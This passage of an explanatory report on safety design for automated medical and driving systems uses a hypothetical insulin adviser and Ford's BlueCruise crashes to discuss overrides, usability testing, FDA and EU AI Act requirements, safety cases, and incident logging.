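For the insulin adviser, a safer design might use a syringe that holds only four hours' supply, which limits how much any single error can deliver. The pump could also block any rate above a maximum set by the ward's doctors. A warning about high rates would have the lowest priority. Nurses may prefer the warning because it interrupts them least, but preference alone is a poor reason to omit the other two safeguards. AECL reversed this order of priority in the Therac-25, leaving out hardware protection and relying partly on messages that operators could not understand.

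Where users want to change or remove a protection, the designer can lock it, set a safe default that users may change, or leave the choice free. These questions help to decide:

1. Could a wrong choice kill or seriously injure someone? If not, leave it free.
2. Would the user notice the mistake in time and be able to undo it? If so, a safe default may be enough.
3. Does anyone ever have a good reason to override the protection? If not, lock it. If so, provide a way out that takes a deliberate step and expires afterwards.
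4. Can the machine reliably tell when the protection should apply? If not, a lock may enforce the wrong action, so people need a way to overrule it.

The answers for some of the settings might look like this:

| Setting | Decision | Reason | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking during BlueCruise | Lock on | The driver may not be watching, and a crash can kill people outside the car. | Switch BlueCruise off and drive. |
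| Cruise speed during BlueCruise | Default to the posted limit, with a small tolerance that shrinks in roadworks | Drivers underestimate the risk, but the car may misread a sign. | Press the accelerator, which the driver must keep holding. |
| Maximum insulin rate | Lock | A sedated patient can't report the symptoms of an overdose. | A second nurse confirms a higher rate, which expires after an hour. |
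| Alarm volume | Default, with a minimum | Some wards are noisier than others, but nobody can hear a silent alarm. | None below the minimum |
| Layout of past readings | Leave free | It makes little difference to safety if the current reading stays in place. | Not needed |

Expiring overrides help because people forget what they have switched off. If a driver switches off Ford's automatic braking, it comes back on when the car is restarted, but it stays off for the rest of the current trip.

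### Counting rejected tools and workarounds

A lock can do harm if it drives people away from a useful tool or leads them to defeat it, as the nurse did by turning the speaker down to zero and drivers do by hanging weights on the steering wheel. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a risk control creates new risks, and that check should cover these responses. Even a mild obstacle can have a drawback. Users found systems more complex when they were forced to pause before getting advice.

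The total harm is:

*total harm = Σ (share of patients treated in each way × harm rate for that way)*

Suppose the hospital is comparing three versions of the adviser. The numbers here are again invented. Without the adviser, 40 of every 10,000 patients suffer a dangerous fall in glucose. When nurses work around a lock, 50 do, because colleagues wrongly assume that the protection is on.

| Version | Dangerous falls when used as intended | Used as intended | Worked around | Not used | Dangerous falls overall |
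|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 20 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 21 |
| Lock with no way out | 10 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 24 |
| Lock that a second nurse can override | 12 | 88% | 4% | 8% | 16 |

Of the three versions, the lock with no override would do best in a test that counted only correct use, but it would harm the most patients on a real ward. The hospital should therefore find out why nurses avoid the lock before removing it. They may be trying to treat patients who need unusually high rates, or a bad sensor may trigger the lock too often.

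Companies can also use predictions that users will reject a safer version as an excuse to give customers whatever they ask for. A company that makes such a prediction should have to support it with a trial, and should also show that people would be less safe without the product. Cicchino's crash comparison makes the latter doubtful for partial automation. A driver who stops using BlueCruise because it won't exceed the speed limit may lose mostly convenience. Automatic braking is different, because drivers who switch it off in annoyance lose a function meant to prevent crashes. In that case, reducing false braking is worth more than adding another warning about switching it off.

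The people who want a setting may not be the ones harmed if it goes wrong. The two men who died in Philadelphia had no say in how fast BlueCruise let another driver go. When the risk falls on others, a user's consent can't justify it, and the case for locking the setting is stronger.

Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that engineers who later modify the product don't undo those decisions by accident. For a lock on the maximum insulin rate, the record should name the overdose it prevents, the reasons nurses gave for wanting a higher rate, and the test results that would justify changing the maximum.

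## Testing, approving and monitoring the design

Each safeguard in a design depends on a prediction about what people will do, for example that a nurse will repeat a blood test with an implausible result before accepting a new insulin rate. Designers test these predictions in four stages.

Designers first test rough versions with a few people at a time and fix whatever confuses them. When the design is final, a larger group of typical users performs every task that could seriously harm someone if it goes wrong. The designers then make the machine fail on purpose to see whether users notice and recover. Finally, they release the system at a few sites to learn how people use it in their ordinary work.

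The limited release of the insulin adviser could begin with the adviser running silently. It would calculate a rate every hour, but only the company would see that rate and compare it with the one the nurse chose. This can expose bad recommendations without endangering anyone, but it can't show whether nurses would follow them. Next, three wards might use the adviser with a low maximum rate, while a doctor reviews every large change.

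The company should decide beforehand which events would stop the release, because incidents are easy to explain away after they happen. It should also expect results to get worse after release, because participants in clinical studies generally have different training and closer supervision than ordinary users, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### The first failure a participant sees

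A nurse who has just caught a false glucose reading in a simulated shift knows that the experimenters plant errors, so she will examine the next reading more closely than she would on her own ward. Her response to the first failure is therefore the best evidence of what she would do at work, and each nurse can provide only one such response.

Suppose 20 nurses each meet three planted failures. Twelve nurses catch the first, 17 the second and 19 the third. Together they catch 48 of 60, or 80 per cent. On a ward where such failures come months apart, the 60 per cent for the first failure is a better estimate of how often nurses would catch one. Even that may be too high, because the nurses know they are in a test.

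The order of the failures also matters. If the false reading always comes first, the designers learn little about how an unsuspecting nurse would respond to a blocked feeding tube. They can rotate the order, but then each failure comes first for only about seven of the 20 nurses. They would need 60 nurses to get 20 first responses to each of the three failures. A team that can't recruit that many should put the most dangerous failure first.

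Before that failure, the adviser should work correctly for long enough that the nurse settles into a routine. An hour of good recommendations can't reproduce the trust that builds over months, so the study should include some nurses who have already used a prototype for several weeks.

Later failures are still useful. If a nurse who is already looking for trouble can't work out what has gone wrong, the problem is in what the adviser shows her. Repetition is also realistic for some devices, and FDA suggests letting participants use a device several times when people normally need practice to become proficient. For a defibrillator that anyone can buy, it recommends only one attempt, because that is all a bystander would get in a real emergency.

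### What the US regulator expects from the final study

Medical-device manufacturers in the United States follow FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) when they test devices with users. FDA revised this guidance in August for the first time since 2016. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision does not fundamentally change what FDA expects from the final study, so the more detailed advice in the 2016 text remains a good guide.

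In that text, FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. The insulin adviser might need 15 intensive-care nurses, 15 agency nurses new to the unit and 15 of the doctors who set glucose targets. The manufacturer's employees should not normally take part. Participants should live in the United States, because clinical practice and units of measurement differ between countries. American and British hospitals, for example, usually report glucose in different units.

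Participants perform all the critical tasks without anyone guiding them. A task is critical if doing it wrongly or skipping it could cause serious harm. The test should include rare tasks if the possible harm is severe. The manufacturer defines success for each task in advance, gives participants the training that real users would get, and then waits before testing them, because people forget. An hour may be enough for some devices, while others need a day or more.

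The experimenters watch what participants do and interview them afterwards. The FDA does not accept interviews in place of observation, because a person can make several errors without noticing any. The experimenters also record "close calls", in which someone makes a dangerous mistake and corrects it in time. If a nurse enters 60 units an hour instead of 6 and deletes the zero before confirming, the patient is safe, but the next nurse to make that mistake may not notice it.

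FDA gives a hypothetical example of how observation and interviews work together. Three participants began to flush an infusion line while it was still attached to the patient. In the interviews, those three and two others who had made no mistake said the options on the screen had confused them. The manufacturer redesigned the screen and tested it again, and nobody repeated the error.

A manufacturer that finds a dangerous error has to retest to show that its change works, not just promise more training or a clearer manual. FDA also rejects promises to correct a harmful design flaw in a later version, although consumer software companies often handle problems this way.

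Some errors remain even after a good redesign. In another of FDA's examples, people testing a blood glucose meter skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They had read the warning and knew about the risk of infection, but said, "that's just not how I do it." FDA accepts that the meter's benefits may outweigh such a risk if no further change to the design is likely to help.

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, requires a similar process. The manufacturer describes the users and the setting, works out how using the device could lead to harm, and evaluates the interface during development (formative evaluation) and again at the end (summative evaluation). The standard doesn't set a number of participants for either evaluation.

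Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, reports that FDA's August revision draws more of its definitions from the standard. One of them is "abnormal use", a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control any further through the interface. A nurse silencing the alarm does not fall into this category if a minimum volume would stop her, because the manufacturer can still control her behaviour through the interface, so the study should include it.

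### What 15 people can show

If a share *p* of users would make a particular error, and *n* people take part in the test, then:

*chance of seeing the error at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If 10 per cent of people make an error, a study with 15 users has a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of observing it at least once. About one such study in five would miss it.

The formula also shows that if nobody in a group of 15 makes the error, the true rate could still be as high as 18 per cent. At that rate, all 15 people would avoid the error about one time in 20, which is the usual cutoff for a 95 per cent bound.

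| Participants | Chance of seeing a 10% error | Chance of seeing a 5% error | Chance of seeing a 1% error | Highest likely error rate if nobody makes the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79% | 54% | 14% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | 26% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 95% | 45% | 4.9% |
| 299 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% | 1.0% |

Suppose all 15 nurses in the final study reject a rate based on a contaminated blood sample. That result is still consistent with nurses accepting the wrong rate up to 18 per cent of the time, or up to 90 times a year if the hospitals that buy the adviser see 500 such samples annually. If one of the 15 accepts the rate, the upper bound rises to 28 per cent, but the designers then have an error they can investigate.

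The calculation assumes that the participants are a random sample of real users, but volunteers may be more careful than their colleagues. Testing 15 nurses 20 times each also provides less evidence than testing 300 nurses once each, because one nurse's responses tend to be similar.

FDA bases its case for 15 participants on a 2003 study by Faulkner, who had 60 people use one program and then drew smaller samples from their results. Samples of five people found 86 per cent of the known problems on average, but the worst found only 55 per cent. Samples of 15 found 97 per cent on average and always at least 90 per cent.

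These figures look better than those in the table because Faulkner counted only the problems that the 60 people had revealed. A problem that affects one user in 1,000 was probably not among them. A problem that only one of the 60 had met would appear in just a quarter of the samples of 15, so most of the problems must have been common for the figures to be this good.

FDA describes the final study as mainly qualitative, meant to find the part of the interface that causes errors. FDA doesn't claim that a study of 15 people can measure an error rate. It also acknowledges that the right sample size for a given device is hard to calculate, because people differ in how likely they are to run into each problem.

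Testing fifteen people per group is enough to find most common problems, but it can't show that a deadly error is rare. For the one or two errors that could kill, designers can test more people on the task where the error occurs, or add a protection such as a maximum pump rate, which they can test thousands of times without participants.

### A safety case for one claim

A safety case brings these results together. It breaks the claim that the adviser is acceptably safe into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. The next table shows one of these smaller claims, with invented results.

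| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a blood sample is contaminated, the nurse gives an insulin overdose in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. |
| Conditions | Adults in intensive care, software version 3.1, nurses who have completed the standard training |
| Evidence about the machine | The developers fed 400 contaminated readings into the adviser. It withheld its recommendation for 380 and missed 20, or 5 per cent. |
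| Evidence about people | With that check switched off, 60 nurses met a contaminated reading as their first failure. Eighteen, or 30 per cent, accepted the wrong rate. |
| Argument | An overdose needs both to fail: 5% × 30% = 1.5%. |
| Strongest objection | The machine and the nurse may miss the same readings. |

The objection is serious because the adviser's check looks for a sudden jump in glucose. The 20 readings it missed had the smallest jumps, which nurses would also find hard to notice. To test this, the team shows only these 20 readings to another 60 nurses, and 48 of them accept the wrong rate. The result is now 5% × 80% = 4%, twice the limit in the claim.

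Even the first calculation was less certain than it looked. With 400 readings, the adviser's true miss rate could be about 7 per cent, which would have brought the total to 2.1.

The team would do better to change the design than to make the claim less ambitious. It could limit how far the insulin rate may rise after a single reading, so that a sample contaminated too slightly for the check to detect could not cause an overdose on its own. The new claim would depend on the pump's limit, which is easier to test than a nurse's attention. It would still face objections, because some patients need a fast increase and a line that contaminates every sample could push the rate up in hourly steps.

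Radpour argues that tests should measure how well the person and the AI perform together, including how often both miss the same hazard. He cites a clinical study that measured doctors and software together and found that AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. A safety case needs this kind of measurement.

Kroll and colleagues make the related point that good benchmark scores are necessary but don't establish safety alone. One of their examples is a health-care model that used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. In the United States, Black patients spend less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs, even though its developers had been watching for bias. A safety case based only on how well the model predicted costs would have looked sound.

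The test conditions in a safety case deserve as much attention as the results. The NTSB notes that the Mach-E's automatic braking had done well in safety tests, but at speeds far below those of the two BlueCruise crashes.

A team can also end up writing a safety case for its own sake. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often carry out risk management activities without reducing any risk. They recommend giving a secure place to relentlessly critical thinkers, whom they call "curmudgeons". For the insulin adviser, the company could pay someone outside the design team to challenge each claim, and publish the objections that the team failed to answer.

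### What a US manufacturer has to submit

In May, FDA (2026) announced a second guidance, which covers the results a manufacturer should submit when it seeks permission to sell a device. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an online meeting for industry, explains how to decide which results to submit.

The manufacturer first asks whether it is modifying a device that FDA has already authorised. If so, it asks whether the change affects the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling. Then it asks whether the device has critical tasks or, for a modified device, whether the change adds or affects any. Finally, it considers the device's history, its complexity and its existing protections, and judges whether FDA needs to see a new test with users. The answers lead to one of three categories,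 as in these examples from the meeting:

| Change | Category | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| Software that finds lesions in the gut gets a better detection algorithm, with the same interface. | 1 | A conclusion and a short summary |
| An implanted infusion pump gets a larger reservoir, with matching changes to its software and labels. | 2 | Reasons why the change affects no critical task |
| The same pump's controls move from a monochrome screen to a colour touchscreen with new icons. | 3 | A full report with a new user test |

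The categories affect only what the manufacturer sends. The manufacturer still has to test to the same standard, manage the risks and keep its records.

Companies that expect to retrain a model can ask the FDA to approve the updates in advance. They submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make and how they will test each one. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. A company that stays within its authorised plan doesn't need a new submission for every update.

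US law exempts decision-support software for health professionals from authorisation if it meets four conditions. FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals from medical tests and sensors. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records, and give its recommendations to a professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

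Software that advises patients can't use this exemption. The insulin adviser would probably fail the last condition, because a nurse can't examine how a model trained on thousands of records arrived at six units an hour.

Software can meet the last condition without professionals checking its advice, because the condition concerns only what they are able to review. Trials of AI advice show that trained doctors often accept wrong answers they could have checked. A company whose product is exempt should still test how often its users check.

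### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles deal directly with confused users and failing machines. If the insulin adviser counts as high-risk, its manufacturer might answer them like this:

| Article | What the law requires | Evidence for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduce them through design where possible, test before release, and keep the analysis up to date. | The ranked list of false beliefs and misuses, with a test result for each design change |
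| 13, instructions | Tell the organisations that use the system its purpose, accuracy and limits, and any foreseeable misuse that could be dangerous. | A statement that the adviser is only for adults, and a test of whether new staff act on it |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice problems, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. | The time nurses take to notice a wrong rate and set a safe one themselves |

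The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse also covers foreseeable interaction with other systems. A manufacturer can't meet Article 9 just by forbidding such misuse in the manual.

Article 14 is harder to satisfy than it looks. The trials with physicians trained in AI showed that being aware of automation bias does not reliably protect people from it. A training slide about the bias might help a manufacturer document compliance, but only a test with wrong recommendations can show whether oversight works. The article also mentions a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Stopping the adviser leaves the pump running at its last rate, so the designers have to build that safe state separately.

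The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for many of these duties. A later law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws and to 2 December 2027 for other AI, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The three articles don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval rules.

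Designers have good reason not to wait, because a product that goes on sale in 2027 depends on decisions they are making now, and a company can't easily reconstruct evidence about early prototypes later.

### Updates that make users wrong

An improved model can be less safe in use. In an invented example, software for bowel examinations misses 100 of every 1,000 growths, nearly all of them flat. Doctors have learned from experience to look carefully for flat growths, so they find 80 of the 100 themselves. An update then reduces the software's misses to 60, but most of these are small growths hidden behind folds. The doctors keep looking for flat ones and find only 15 of the 60, so the number of growths missed by both software and doctors rises from 20 to 45.

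| | Software misses | Doctors find | Patients' growths that nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After the update | 60 | 15 | 45 |

The software has improved by 40 per cent on its own test, but the number of growths that nobody finds has more than doubled. Nothing on the screen has changed, so the update resembles FDA's example of a category 1 change, which needs only a short summary. In its broader general guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to analyse every part of the user's interaction that a modification affects "either directly or indirectly". A careful manufacturer would include what users have learned about the old version's mistakes.

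Designers should test an update with experienced users, because newcomers have no old habits to unlearn. They can pick cases where the old and new versions differ and see whether users still check in the right places. When a change corrects a known problem, FDA also suggests showing people both versions and asking whether the new one could cause a different kind of difficulty. If an update adds or changes an operating mode, the team also has to repeat the search for mode confusion.

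Users need to hear about a change when it affects what they do, because update notes are easy to skip. For example, the first time a nurse sees a recommendation based on live feeding data, the screen can display a message that the figure is now live and that she no longer has to check the pump.

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage a bad update can do, but it can also confuse users. An agency nurse who works on two wards may have to use both versions in one night. The company can avoid this by updating one whole hospital at a time. It should also keep the previous version ready, although going back would be another change for users who have just adapted.

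### How companies learn about accidents

Ford found out about the fatal San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked for details. Both cars could send data to Ford wirelessly, but Ford had not designed its data-collection programmes to detect crashes, and they did not transmit whether the airbags had gone off.

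The Philadelphia car automatically called the emergency number after the impact, but the data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on. In San Antonio, the owner had probably never enabled the emergency-call feature.

Since July 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required carmakers to report serious crashes, such as those in which someone died, an airbag deployed or a vehicle needed towing, if partial automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. But carmakers can report only the crashes they know about. By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85 per cent of the total. The next two companies had filed 99 and 60, and nine had filed fewer than ten each.

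Tesla's share of the reports is high partly because its cars send it crash data wirelessly, so one cannot conclude that its system causes 85 per cent of such crashes. Wireless data was the source for 83 per cent of Tesla's reports, while Ford filed 35 reports in the same period and may have learned of only two of those crashes this way. Without any of the reports based on wireless data, Tesla's share falls to a little over half, on the NTSB's percentages. This correction is rough, because Tesla would have heard about some of those crashes by other means.

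The remaining difference could come from the number of cars, how far people drive with the system on, or how safe the system is. It's impossible to tell which from the reports without the miles driven in each mode. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that carmakers report those miles, and in 2026 it closed the recommendation, judging NHTSA's response unacceptable. It also concluded that the database probably misses many crashes, so a company with few reports may have a safe system or may not be looking for crashes.

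In April, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require that new cars with partial automation notify their manufacturer of any crash that meets the reporting rules.

### What the machine should record

Investigators of the two BlueCruise crashes also lacked data from the cars. In San Antonio, the car's main BlueCruise module did not record the crash, and the wireless data stopped five and a half minutes before impact. In Philadelphia, the module kept only the last two seconds, too little to show how the car ahead of the Ford had moved. Neither car recorded whether its speed-limit function was on. Without Ford's help, the police could not have found out whether the driver was using BlueCruise.

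The EU has required event recorders in new car models since July 2022. According to the NTSB, these must record the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The United States has lengthened its required recording from 5 to 20 seconds but still does not require data on automation. NHTSA planned to consider requiring that data, then dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB now wants recorders to show whether the automation was available and on, whether it failed to start, which alerts it gave the driver and which faults it had.

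A log should distinguish between what the machine tried to do and what it did. The Philadelphia car's data show that it requested a collision warning, but not whether the driver received one. The insulin adviser's log should separate the rate it recommended, the rate the nurse confirmed and the rate the pump delivered. It should also include the glucose reading and its time, the feeding data, the confidence figure shown on the screen, every alarm and override, and the software version. The log should cover hours of normal operation too, because a count of accidents is hard to interpret without the hours of use.

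Such records can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Suppose nurses take 20 seconds on average to accept a recommendation in the first month and 4 seconds in the sixth, and the share they reject falls from 8 per cent to 1. They may have become quicker at a familiar task, or they may have stopped checking. The hospital can find out by planting a false reading in a simulated shift. It should also look at close calls, such as when a nurse corrects a rate just after confirming it.

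Staff and drivers also have interests in this data. Ford's cars transmit data only if the owner consents, and nurses who expect a manager to use the log against them may avoid the adviser or share a login. A hospital can reduce that risk by letting a safety team see individual entries and giving managers only totals. The hospital should also name someone to read the log each week, with the authority to switch the adviser off, because the company may learn of an overdose as late as Ford learned of its crashes.
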